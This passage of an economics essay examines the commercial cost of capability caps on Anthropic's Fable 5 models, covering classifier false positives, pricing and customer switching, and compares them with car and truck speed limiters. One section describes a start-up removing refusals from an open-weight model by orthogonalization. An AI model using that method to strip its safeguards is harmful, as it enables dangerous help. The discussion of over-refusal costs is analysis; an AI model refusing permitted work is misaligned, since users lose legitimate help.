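On 7 August Anthropic released a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Staff had rewritten the rules that define which requests are dangerous, asked outside experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 could now explain a blood test, help a student with biology homework and give doctors more support with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers therefore couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

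Of every 100 biology requests that the old classifier diverted, Fable 5 would now answer about 85. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and those with both good and bad uses. By Anthropic's later standard, most of the biology fallbacks in June had been false positives.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% fall in biology interventions that Anthropic advertised that day was probably the August improvement, not a further one.

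Competition may not be why Anthropic narrowed the cap. Anthropic had promised at launch to reduce false positives, before it could have seen many customers leave. Better classifiers would also have let a company with no rivals narrow the cap without making anyone less safe. There is some evidence of competitive pressure, though. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

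Anthropic mostly gave up the safety margin, which blocked harmless questions. It kept the cap on the most dangerous biology, even though the cap makes Fable useless to a drug developer who might otherwise pay a great deal for it. A simple race between sellers would have put pressure on both the margin and the cap. Anthropic may have treated them differently because blocking harmless questions does very little for the public, while a single mistake with a pathogen could be a catastrophe for both the public and Anthropic.

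### Fable 5.2 and the vetted alternatives

Anthropic again used two names for one model in its next upgrade, and priced both versions at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 9 November 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) confirms in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the versions differ only in their safeguards, mainly those for biology and cybersecurity.

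Outside those areas, the gap between the versions can be tiny. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the cap matters most, the company's comparison table gives only Mythos's scores, so a buyer can't tell from it how much ability the cap removes.

The cap also becomes more restrictive over time if the fallback model stays the same. Most of Anthropic's apps still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, although the company has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. A network engineer whose request triggers the classifier in December gets an answer from the same model as in June, while answers to other requests have improved. Alberto predicted in July that stricter safeguards might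 hold the public to the level of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. He was wrong about most work but right about flagged cybersecurity requests.

Users with a good reason to want the missing ability can get it through trusted access. Project Glasswing had about 50 partners in April and 150 in June, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). Anthropic has since set up two programmes that organisations can apply to, one for security teams and one for life scientists. It can lift each set of limits separately, and its original plan for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. The cybersecurity programme also covers the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so vetted users don't have to buy the most expensive model to have the limits lifted.

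Axios reported in June that OpenAI similarly gave unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. In Anthropic's comparison table, OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 61% on a cybersecurity test where Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The two companies used different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

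A security firm that leaves Anthropic because of the cybersecurity cap would still have to pass OpenAI's vetting to get full access there. It could instead use a model that anyone can download, but that model would be weaker. A student whose biology homework triggers a classifier could switch far more easily, because other companies' ordinary filters were less strict. Rivals therefore put more pressure on Anthropic to reduce false positives than to give unvetted users its strongest hacking capabilities, which is consistent with what happened between June and November.

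### Whether customers left

Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the launch, but more slowly. Mowshowitz puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the company returned to an operating loss.

Fable 5's safety margins were widest early in that quarter, because the stricter coding classifier arrived on 1 July and the biology restrictions weren't eased until August. The shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter. So the cap didn't stop Anthropic from adding about $5 billion in quarterly revenue, though it may have stopped it from adding more. The revenue figures cover the whole company, including customers who never used Fable 5.

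Mowshowitz suggests several reasons for the slowdown: Fable's data rules, users' dislike of recent Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI, and a seasonal dip. The safety classifiers aren't among them. They could still have led customers to leave Anthropic, but three other features of Fable 5 gave people reasons to leave at the same time.

| Reason to leave | Who was affected | What Anthropic changed later |
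| --- | --- | --- |
| The cap | People with flagged requests, especially in biology, cybersecurity and some programming | Fewer false positives from August |
| Data retention | Businesses that had negotiated for Anthropic to keep none of their data | A way for them to store the data themselves |
| Capacity limits | Subscribers, who could use Fable 5 only briefly without paying extra | Access to Fable 5.2 for all the main paid plans |
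| Price | Everyone who paid by the token | Cheaper reuse of material in September, and a 20% cut in November |

The 30-day retention rule probably drove away some businesses that never saw a fallback. Forrester warned its clients that they couldn't opt out of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its official evaluation because it would have had to hand over its secret questions.

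Anthropic uses retained customer data to defend the model's capability cap, so a bank might lose confidentiality because of the cap even if it never asks about viruses. Anthropic eventually relaxed its retention policy too. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Automated safety checks will run on the data there, which keeps the protection and removes most of the burden.

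A drop in use caused by capacity limits could also be mistaken for a reaction to the cap. Anthropic originally included Fable 5 in subscriptions for two weeks, after which users would have to pay for credits. When the model returned in July, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and only until 7 July. Alberto took this as a sign that Anthropic was short of computing power. Someone who stopped using Fable 5 on 8 July may have done so because their subscription no longer included it, not because of the safeguards.

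The evidence is clearest for price. Willison (2026) quotes Drew Breunig, a writer on AI, who recalled that Fable 5 was incredible but so expensive that developers began to think about which work needed it. Opus and several rival models were good enough for most of their code. These developers chose a cheaper tier to save money, and they would have had the same reason to if Fable 5 had been uncapped. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that new model prices and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so some of the slowdown came from lower prices rather than from customers leaving.

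Other users stayed despite the safeguards. Osmani, a software developer, called Fable the most capable model he had used for real work, and it had found a bug that both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had missed. He considered the trouble with its safeguards an early problem that could be solved. He put up with them because the rest of the model was so good, as one would expect of customers when a seller has a lead over its rivals. The best evidence that the safeguards drove users away comes from Perla's users, but they were already customers of a service for switching between models, so they were probably quicker to leave than most.

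Anthropic could use its own records to separate the cap's effect from the other causes. The August update changed the biology safeguards but not the price or the retention rule. If spending by health and biology users rose 30% over the following weeks while spending by lawyers and accountants rose 10%, the extra 20 points would be a rough estimate of the spending Anthropic had been losing to false positives. The estimate wouldn't cover professional biologists, who still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research, or anyone who had given up on Claude in June and never tried it again.

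## What AI prices and usage say about why people choose weaker models

The large AI companies each sell several models at once, and many customers pick one well below the best, like the developers who saved Fable 5 for their hardest code and used weaker models for the rest. Price is a simpler explanation for these choices than contentment with less powerful AI or a preference for it.

### What the models cost

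The table gives list prices in dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI prices come from the late November 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Models overview* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*. The GPT-6 Luna price is the standard rate OpenAI listed in September. *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (Faisal, 2026) gives Google's rates for Gemini 4 from 1 December, and *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (Morph, 2026) gives the October price of Google's cheapest model.

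| Company | Strong | Middle | Cheap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 | Claude Opus 5.5: $4 / $20; Claude Sonnet 5.5: $2 / $10 | Claude Haiku 5.5: from $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 | GPT-6.2 Sol: $2 / $10 | GPT-6 Luna: $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon: $4 / $20 | Gemini 4 Neon: $3 / $15; Gemini 4 Hydrogen: $1.50 / $7.50 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: $0.10 / $0.40 |

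At Anthropic and OpenAI, the strongest model costs up to 80 times as much as the cheapest. A firm that used a billion input tokens and 200 million output tokens a year would pay $16,000 for Fable 5.2 and as little as $200 for Haiku 5.5. If Haiku does the work well enough, the firm will choose it whether or not it cares about safety.

### How companies describe their cheaper models

Anthropic recommends Haiku 5.5 for "high-volume, latency-sensitive tasks", meaning large amounts of work that need quick answers, and describes Sonnet 5.5 as its best combination of speed and intelligence. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* says the models differ mainly in how hard a problem each can reliably handle, and in the higher price and lower speed that come with that ability. It presents safety as a difference only between Fable and Mythos.

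In August, Google described its Flash-Lite models as its most cost-efficient and several Flash models as "built for speed". OpenAI's price list does not describe Sol or Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rates that model's reasoning and speed alongside its price.

These companies could truthfully advertise a small model as less useful to an attacker. Perhaps they don't expect customers to pay for that, or don't want to imply that their best models are dangerous.

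Someone who moves from Fable to Opus 5.5 or Sonnet 5.5 is not necessarily choosing a capped model over an uncapped one, because all three have cybersecurity limits.

### Why weaker models are cheap

A smaller model does less arithmetic for each token, so its maker needs fewer chips to serve the same number of customers. It also tends to answer faster, and speed is valuable in itself. OpenAI charges 40% less than its standard rate for some GPT-6.2 Astra requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours. Its Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate, so the price of a million input tokens ranges from $4.80 to $24 for the same model. Anthropic charges double for a version of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast. A company that picks Haiku to answer customers during live chats may be choosing it for its speed rather than because it is weaker.

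Companies also set prices to attract customers with different budgets. *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a theoretical market in which people who get little value from AI use a cheap open-weight model, while those who get a lot stay with a premium one. The premium seller's best response is to cut prices for the people in between. A low price for a middle tier may therefore be a response to rivals. A small model also saves its maker money, unlike a damaged good, which is a product deliberately made worse so that it can be sold for less.

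Google doubled the price of Carbon on 1 December because an introductory offer had ended. Anyone who moved to a weaker Google model that week had an obvious reason unrelated to safety.

The price per token can also mislead, because a model that costs half as much per token but needs three times as many tokens costs 50% more for the job. Anthropic says its more intelligent models often cost less per task for this reason. It also recommends combining models, with a cheap one doing the work and a strong one checking it. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its adviser came within 10% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the price. In token counts, a customer who combines models this way might look like a heavy user of a weaker model, even though the work depends on the stronger one.

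AI companies charge extra for some features that add no ability. Anthropic charges 10% more to process data only in the United States. OpenAI charges the same 10% for processing in a chosen region, or on systems that meet FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services. Customers pay these surcharges because their own rules or clients forbid the ordinary service, so they are buying permission (A in the buyer's calculation). Neither company lists a surcharge for a capability cap.

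### What customers do when they can switch

Much of the economic research on demand for language models uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that more than 5 million developers use it. Switching models is easy there, so the data shows which models people choose when they have real alternatives.

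Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures for 249 models from January to April 2025 and examined how usage changed around three releases. Use of each new model jumped and then settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, but use of competing models didn't visibly change. Two new Google models gained users with no obvious drop in the use of any rival.

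Fradkin's method assumes that nothing else affected demand at the same time and that the releases didn't draw people to OpenRouter or drive them away. OpenRouter was also growing, from around 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion, so a rival could have lost much of its market share while its usage stayed the same.

Price and test scores didn't fully explain which models people used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test with its extended reasoning turned off. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, yet Claude remained the most popular model in both coding apps Fradkin examined. Fradkin suggests Claude may have had qualities the tests missed, a stronger brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. Customers might stay with a capped model for any of these reasons, even if they don't value the cap.

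Large firms seldom leave an AI provider. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11% of enterprise teams changed model providers in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. Yet Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, and OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%. According to the paper, this happened because firms usually add a new provider and keep the old one.

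Part of the argument that competition removes caps is weaker when firms use several AI suppliers. The two-seller game makes most sense if customers who dislike a cap take all their business elsewhere, but these firms can send a rival only the requests the cap affects. If a firm spends $100,000 a year with Anthropic and 3% of that goes on flagged requests, Anthropic loses about $3,000 a year. A cap that costs the seller so little could last for years, but it would also protect outsiders less, because users could get the missing help from the rival.

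It isn't clear how many customers split their work like this. Fradkin found that four popular apps each used a mix of models. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They found that a growing share of firms used several models, but most concentrated their use on one, which suggests they were trying out the others. An app may serve thousands of people with different tastes, which could explain why apps use a wider mix than most firms. A firm that relies on one model has more reason to leave altogether if a cap interferes with its work.

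### How much price matters

Demirer and colleagues also made a preliminary estimate of the short-run price elasticity of demand, which was just above one. At that elasticity, if a company cuts its price by 10%, customers use slightly over 10% more, so they spend about as much as before.

The elasticity gives a rough way to put a price on a cap. If a cap reduced use of a model by 5.5% and the elasticity was 1.1, the cap would have the same effect on use as a price rise of about 5%, and the seller could win back the lost use by cutting the price by about as much. But the elasticity is an average, and a small discount won't bring back a biologist who can't use the model at all.

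OpenRouter's own study, quoted in Tunguz (2025), reaches a different conclusion, that price elasticity is weak and even drastic differences in cost don't fully shift demand. Both findings could be right, because customers may use more of a model when its price falls but still refuse to switch to a cheaper one they like less.

Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Yet their share of tokens stays below 30%, according to a passage from the paper quoted in whoisnnamdi's *Tokens Aren't Fungible*. Aubakirova, Atallah and Clark (2026), whose study for OpenRouter covers 100 trillion tokens, put the share at about 30%. Tunguz gives 22–25%, with a brief peak of 35% in mid-2025. Their share of spending is much smaller, about 4% if they account for 30% of tokens and each token costs a tenth as much as a closed-model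 one.

Customers also moved towards stronger models during 2025. asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger* quotes a later version of the Demirer paper, which found that the median intelligence score, weighted by use, rose from 0.30 in January to 0.44 by the end of the year. Half of all tokens were then going through models that scored at least 0.44. The researchers interpret this as firms using lower prices to buy better AI. Some of the rise would have happened anyway, because a customer who always bought a middle-tier model would have got a more intelligent one in December than in January. Still, customers don't seem to want less ability for its own sake.

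None of this measures demand for a safety cap. The usage figures predate the sale of Fable 5, and they don't compare a capped model with an otherwise identical uncapped one. OpenRouter's data also leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly, and programming and role-play make up an unusually large part of its traffic. Even complete usage data wouldn't explain why people chose the models they used.

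### Customers who want fewer limits

Customers who want a model without Fable 5's limits could potentially use an open-weight one. Most OpenRouter traffic still goes to closed models, which cost much more. Most customers evidently don't value freedom from limits enough to switch, though that doesn't mean they value the limits.

Some people probably choose open-weight models for their freedom from content rules. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play accounted for 52% of the use of open models, compared with 15–20% for programming. Role-players may want to avoid rules that interrupt their stories, or they may be hobbyists who want a cheap model.

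A few companies make the absence of limits their main selling point. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". The company takes GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and removes most of its refusals by a method called orthogonalization. Engineers compare the model's internal activity when it refuses requests and when it answers them, then edit the model so that it can no longer produce the pattern associated with refusing. Abliteration says this doesn't affect the model's reasoning or coding.

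Abliteration aims its product at security work that other models refuse to do. According to Gizmodo, it seems to be targeting developers annoyed by strict safeguards, especially Anthropic's. But removing refusals doesn't give GLM-5.3 capabilities it never had. A network engineer who switches from Fable 5.2 to Abliteration gives up a stronger, restricted model for a weaker one that rarely refuses.

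Even Abliteration, a seller whose appeal is its lack of restrictions, finds some restrictions worth having. It says its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm.

There don't seem to be any public usage or revenue figures for Abliteration, so outsiders can't tell how large this market is. Sales would be an imperfect measure anyway. They would understate demand, because people with the right skills can modify an open-weight model themselves. Some customers may also be researchers who want to study an unrestricted model, not use it for everyday work.

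OpenAI's prices give a better idea of what fewer limits might be worth. GPT-6 Cyber, which is available only through trusted access, costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Rosalind, OpenAI's trusted-access model for the life sciences, costs the same as GPT-6 Astra, and so does a version set up for legal work.

A security firm that pays double for GPT-6 Cyber must think the difference is worth at least the extra price. That premium may also cover extra training or higher running costs, not just the removal of a cap. Still, it suggests that OpenAI expects some customers to pay a lot for more cybersecurity ability, while nothing in its price list suggests that anyone would pay for less.

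### How to measure the value of a cap

Comparing two models that cost the same isn't enough to show why people choose one over the other. Since 1 December, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon have had identical list prices. Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, against 42.5% for Opus, while Opus scored 45.5% on FrontierCode, a coding test, against 41.1% for Carbon. If an accounting firm chose Carbon and a software company chose Opus, their choices would be weak evidence of demand for either model's safeguards.

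A good study would let every buyer choose between a capped and an uncapped version of the same model. Most Fable 5 customers couldn't make that choice. The two versions should have the same price, speed, ability on ordinary tasks, data-retention rules and usage allowances. If safety checks slow the capped version, the researchers should slow the other by the same amount.

Equal prices are only a starting point, because buyers who never notice the cap might pick either version at random. The researchers should therefore also vary the price of the capped version. They could tell half the buyers only what that version can't do, and tell the other half whom the cap protects as well. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of buyers who choose the capped version:

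| Price of the capped version | Told only what it can't do | Also told whom it protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% higher | 2% | 12% |
| The same | 30% | 45% |
| 10% lower | 55% | 65% |
| 20% lower | 75% | 80% |

At equal prices, 30% of buyers who know only about the lost ability still choose the capped version, so choosing it at that price is poor evidence of demand for safety. The top row is more informative, because hearing about the protection raises the share willing to pay 10% extra from 2% to 12%. About one buyer in ten would therefore pay that much because of the people the cap protects.

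The study should run for at least a couple of months. Fradkin found that use of a new model takes a few weeks to settle, and buyers need time to discover how often the cap limits them. The researchers should also record what each buyer uses the model for, so they can identify the few who lose most from the cap, which an average wouldn't show.

The hardest part of such a study is that nobody should offer strangers an uncapped model that could help them make a biological weapon. Researchers could instead cap a harmless subject such as tax law, but that would measure only how much people dislike losing an ability, because the cap wouldn't protect anyone from an epidemic. A better option would be to vet a varied group of businesses, including banks, hospitals and software companies, and give them access to both the capped and uncapped versions. Vetted businesses may be more cautious than the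 average customer, so the study would probably overestimate how many people would pay for a cap.

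## Speed limiters on cars and trucks

Some carmakers have limited the top speed of their cars since the 1980s, and many trucking companies have long done the same with their fleets. A modern engine's computer can stop a vehicle from accelerating past a set speed. Adding this cap costs almost nothing, and two vehicles can be identical except for it.

### The German 250 km/h agreement

In 1987 BMW launched a 12-cylinder version of its 7 Series saloon and limited it to 250 km/h (155 mph). Drivers can legally go that fast on long stretches of the German autobahn, and some politicians wanted to impose a general speed limit there. According to the industry news site Just Auto, BMW's voluntary cap defused that effort. Mercedes-Benz, Audi and others adopted the same limit, though Porsche did not. Anschutz (2026), in *Why 155 MPH Became The Top Speed For So Many Cars*, writes that most carmakers followed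 BMW.

Thapar, in *The curious case of the 250kph speed limiter*, traces the agreement to the late 1970s, when the transport minister rejected a proposed limit of 120 km/h. In both accounts, the carmakers capped their cars to keep the government from limiting everybody's speed. They probably gave up very little, because few people can drive at 250 km/h for long in ordinary traffic. A general limit of 120 km/h would have made every powerful car less attractive.

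The threat of a law worked like the penalty in the two-seller game, except that a law would have affected the whole industry, not just the company that ignored the limit. Porsche could sell faster cars and still benefit from the unrestricted roads that its rivals had helped preserve by limiting their cars' speed.

By 2005 the other companies were starting to depart from the agreement. Just Auto reported that Mercedes would set the limiter on its AMG performance models to 280 or 300 km/h if the customer asked, and that BMW might let its M models reach 320 km/h. Audi had sold a few cars limited to 280 km/h as a test, without discussing it publicly. Lexus also wanted to drop the limit but was waiting for Audi to go first. Ordinary BMWs and Mercedes would keep the limit.

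Customers who cared about status put pressure on the carmakers. A six-cylinder Porsche Boxster could reach 256 km/h, so it could overtake more expensive cars that were limited to 250 km/h. One German executive called this "ridiculous". European Rubber Journal's *Carmakers are dropping 250kph speed limiters* adds that these cars sell in small numbers but have high profit margins. The cap was also easy to evade. Just Auto quotes an analyst who said many owners replaced the engine chips.

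The companies later began charging customers to raise the limit. Thapar notes that Audi RS7 buyers could pay 2.6 million rupees for a performance pack that included a top speed of 305 km/h. Another package raised the top speed of the Mercedes-AMG E63 S from 250 to 300 km/h. This fits the damaged-goods pattern, since buyers could escape the limit by paying more. Ordinary models kept their cap, and Thapar doubts that many buyers of a diesel C-Class are desperate to remove it.

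Thapar also gives the cap some of the credit for the fall in German road deaths from 13,041 in 1980 to 3,275 in 2018. The cap's contribution was probably tiny, because cars became much safer over those decades and very few people were driving above 250 km/h. The carmakers gained the most from the cap, along with drivers who enjoy an autobahn without speed limits.

Japanese carmakers made a similar agreement to cap engines at 280 horsepower and top speeds at 180 km/h. According to Thapar, they abandoned the power cap in 2004 but kept the speed cap. No public road in Japan has a limit above 120 km/h, so law-abiding drivers would have no use for a higher top speed. But extra power improves acceleration at any speed, which may be why competition removed only the power cap.

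### Volvo's 180 km/h cap

In 2019 Volvo Cars announced that it would limit all its new cars to 180 km/h (112 mph) from 2020. It argued that above certain speeds, safety equipment and good road design can no longer prevent severe injuries. Håkan Samuelsson, then its chief executive, admitted that the limit was "not a cure-all" but said it was worthwhile if it saved even one life. When the limit took effect, Volvo Cars said it felt obliged to take such steps "even if this means losing potential customers". It also introduced the Care Key, which lets owners set a lower limit, for example before lending the car to a young driver.

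Volvo considered its customers when it set the cap at 180 km/h (112 mph). A cap of 120 or 130 km/h would have affected far more journeys, but Auto Express' *Volvo limits new cars to 112mph top speed* reports that the company feared losing its customer base if it set the limiter at the national speed limit. carsales' *All Volvo cars now limited to 180km/h* mentions pressure from buyers in Germany, where 180 km/h is legal on parts of the autobahn.

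The company's German branch tried to show that even those buyers would lose little. In July 2020 it had twelve journalists drive two versions of the XC60, a mid-sized SUV, around a 458 km route that was nearly all autobahn. The new version had the cap, and the previous year's could reach 220 km/h. Volvo Car Germany's *Absicherung auf 180 km/h Höchstgeschwindigkeit ist „ausschließlich emotionale Diskussion“* (2020) gives these averages:

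| | Capped at 180 km/h | Able to reach 220 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average speed | 120.6 km/h | 122.8 km/h |
| Difference in time | 4 minutes slower | |
| Difference in fuel | 5.2 litres less | |

At the diesel price of the time, 5.2 litres cost about €5.60. Saving that much by arriving four minutes later works out to about €85 an hour. But anyone could save the same fuel by driving an uncapped car more slowly, so this isn't much of a reason to buy a capped one. Volvo also had an interest in the result and acknowledged that the test was not representative.

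The same press release cites a survey in which 60% of German car owners thought a general autobahn speed limit made sense. Like the polls on AI rules, this is weak evidence that they would choose a capped product themselves, since buying a speed-capped Volvo would not slow other drivers.

IEEE Spectrum's *Volvo Sets a Top Speed for All its Cars* points out that the cap mainly affects lawbreakers and autobahn drivers, and questions how many deaths it could prevent. Most Volvo owners never drive fast enough to reach the cap, so they don't notice it and it changes little about how they drive. It might still help if the few drivers it slows down are unusually dangerous.

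The cap still applied in 2026. Volvo Cars' *Volvo EX60* (2026), the specification sheet for a new electric SUV, lists versions with 374, 510 and 680 horsepower, all with a top speed of 180 km/h. The most powerful reaches 100 km/h in 3.9 seconds, two seconds sooner than the least powerful. Volvo thus still charges for quicker acceleration, which drivers can use below the cap. Empire Volvo Cars Smithtown's *Volvo EX60*, an American dealer's page, describes the top speed as "governed", which shows that the cap is deliberate. Buyers can't pay to remove the cap, although Volvo Car Germany said that police and rescue vehicles would come without it.

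Volvo's sales don't suggest that the cap drove away many customers. The company sold 642,253 cars in 2018 and 705,452 in 2019, the year it announced the cap. Buyers didn't have to accept the cap yet, so the 10% rise shows at most that the announcement didn't badly damage the brand. Sales fell during the pandemic in 2020, as most carmakers' did, then reached a record of about 763,000 in 2024 before falling again in 2025.

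Over those years, Volvo also launched electric models, parts shortages held back production across the industry, and tariffs and Chinese competition later affected sales. Volvo could have lost some German customers to BMW and gained more elsewhere for unrelated reasons. A better test would compare its market share in Germany with its share in countries where driving at 180 km/h is illegal. If the German share fell after 2020 and the others didn't, the cap would be a plausible cause.

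The move to electric cars may also have made it easier for Volvo to keep the cap. InsideEVs' *Volvo Limits Speed To 180 Km/h* observes that electric cars often have lower top speeds and travel further on a charge when driven more slowly. The cap removed the advantage Volvo's petrol cars had over its electric ones at high speed. Customers who wanted a faster car could buy one from Volvo's sister brand, Polestar, which WapCar's *Volvo officially caps top speed at 180 km/h* says was exempt.

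### Do limiters make trucks safer?

A heavy truck needs a long distance to stop, and when it hits a car, the people in the car usually suffer most. Slowing the truck down therefore protects people outside it. The largest American study of whether limiters reduce crashes is *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), a report for the US Department of Transportation.

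The study used records from 20 trucking fleets for 2007 to 2009, covering 15,866 crashes that ranged from scraped mirrors to fatal collisions. Its summary gives a total of about 138,000 trucks, but this is a count of truck-years, so a truck that appears in all three years is counted three times.

Researchers who didn't know which fleets used limiters then picked out the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe, about 15% of the total. These were mostly on roads with speed limits of at least 60 mph (97 km/h), and included trucks rear-ending other vehicles. The table gives crashes per 100 trucks per year.

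| | With limiters | Without limiters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All crashes, fleets combined | 11.0 | 16.4 |
| All crashes, average of the fleets' rates | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| Crashes a limiter could affect, fleets combined | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Crashes a limiter could affect, average of the fleets' rates | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Limiters look very effective in the first row, but in the second, the fleets with limiters crashed slightly more. The rows differ because combining the fleets gives more weight to the big ones. Suppose one fleet has 9,900 trucks and 10 crashes per 100 trucks, while another has 100 trucks and 30 crashes per 100. The combined rate is 10.2, but the average of the two rates is 20. Hanowski and colleagues considered the averages more reliable. The gap between 11.2 and 9.1 could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that fleets with limiters had fewer crashes overall.

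The evidence is better for the crashes a limiter could affect. In a statistical model that allowed for differences between individual fleets, fleets without limiters had 1.94 times as many of these crashes per truck. If limiters caused the whole difference, they would roughly halve these crashes. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 3.49.

These companies chose whether to use limiters, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A company that limits its trucks might also train its drivers better, maintain its brakes more carefully or dismiss people who speed. Hanowski and colleagues reply that a generally careful company should have fewer crashes of every kind, but that the fleets with limiters had fewer crashes only of the kind that limiters could affect.

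That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out every alternative. A company could be strict about speeding but careless about reversing in its own yard. The researchers also lacked mileage figures. If the trucks without limiters spent more time on fast roads, they would have had more high-speed crashes even if the limiters had no effect. Assigning limiters to trucks at random within each company would have dealt with both problems.

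### Why fleets cap their own trucks

Most large companies use limiters without a law requiring them to. Surveys cited by Hanowski and colleagues found that 60 to 63% of fleets used them on at least some trucks, and their own interviews suggested 75 to 80%. The usual setting was between 62 and 70 mph (100 to 113 km/h), so these caps affect everyday motorway driving, unlike Volvo's.

These companies save money by driving more slowly. A truck uses more fuel at high speed because air resistance rises steeply, and it wears out its tyres and brakes sooner. A Canadian government study that compared the cost of fuel with the value of faster deliveries found that running at 105 km/h cut overall costs by 2% compared with 113 km/h, and by 9.5% compared with 121 km/h.

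In another survey, 76% of respondents said limiters had saved fuel, and 44% said they had reduced tyre wear. Only 103 people answered, about 7% of those asked, and satisfied users may have been more likely to reply. Insurers hesitated to cut fleets' premiums in advance for using limiters, and expected safer companies to benefit later through fewer claims.

The company pays for the fuel, but the driver controls the speed and may ignore an instruction to slow down. American companies have traditionally paid drivers by the mile, which gives drivers a reason to hurry. A driver who earns 60 cents a mile and could hold 70 mph for ten hours would lose 50 miles, or $30, by slowing to 65. A limiter lets the company enforce a lower top speed, much as a school might restrict a chatbot that its pupils would rather use freely.

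Drivers generally prefer not to have the cap. In a 2007 survey by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, more than 80% of respondents said they would rather work for a company that didn't require one. Yet many worked for companies that did, and described the limiter as part of a trade-off for higher pay and better benefits.

Owner-operators have much less to gain from a limiter, because they choose their own speed and pay for their own fuel. They can already slow down to save diesel on a quiet day, and a limiter would stop them from driving faster when an urgent delivery pays well.

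OOIDA also argues that limiters make roads more dangerous, because cars come up behind slower trucks and change lanes to get past. In Canadian researchers' computer simulations of a stretch of motorway in Toronto, limiting trucks to 105 km/h improved safety by an average of 16%, with gains in 21 of 30 simulations. But the objection has some merit on busy roads, because limiters could reduce safety when traffic exceeded 1,250 vehicles per lane per hour, especially near junctions.

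### Why a trade body asked for a law

In 2006 the American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents trucking companies, petitioned the US government to require limiters set at no more than 68 mph (109 km/h) on heavy trucks. Ten companies, led by Schneider National, made a similar request. The ATA cited safety, fuel savings and lower maintenance costs, but its members could already get these benefits by limiting their own trucks.

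A law requiring limiters would also have helped the companies that already used them. A company with limiters can lose urgent deliveries to a faster rival, and it can lose drivers to one that lets them cover more miles. Those disadvantages disappear if every truck has the same limit. Under a 68 mph rule, a company already running at 65 mph would not have to change anything, while its faster competitors would have to slow down. The proposal therefore suited the ATA's larger members commercially, although the ATA's safety concerns may still have been sincere.

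Regulators proposed a speed limiter rule in 2016, with possible limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph. They estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year, plus $848 million in fuel and emissions. The annual cost ranged from $209 million to $1.56 billion, depending on the limit. They also expected the rule could put small owner-operators at a disadvantage and reduce their profits. A 1991 government study had estimated that limiters would save only about 30 lives a year, according to FleetOwner, a trucking magazine.

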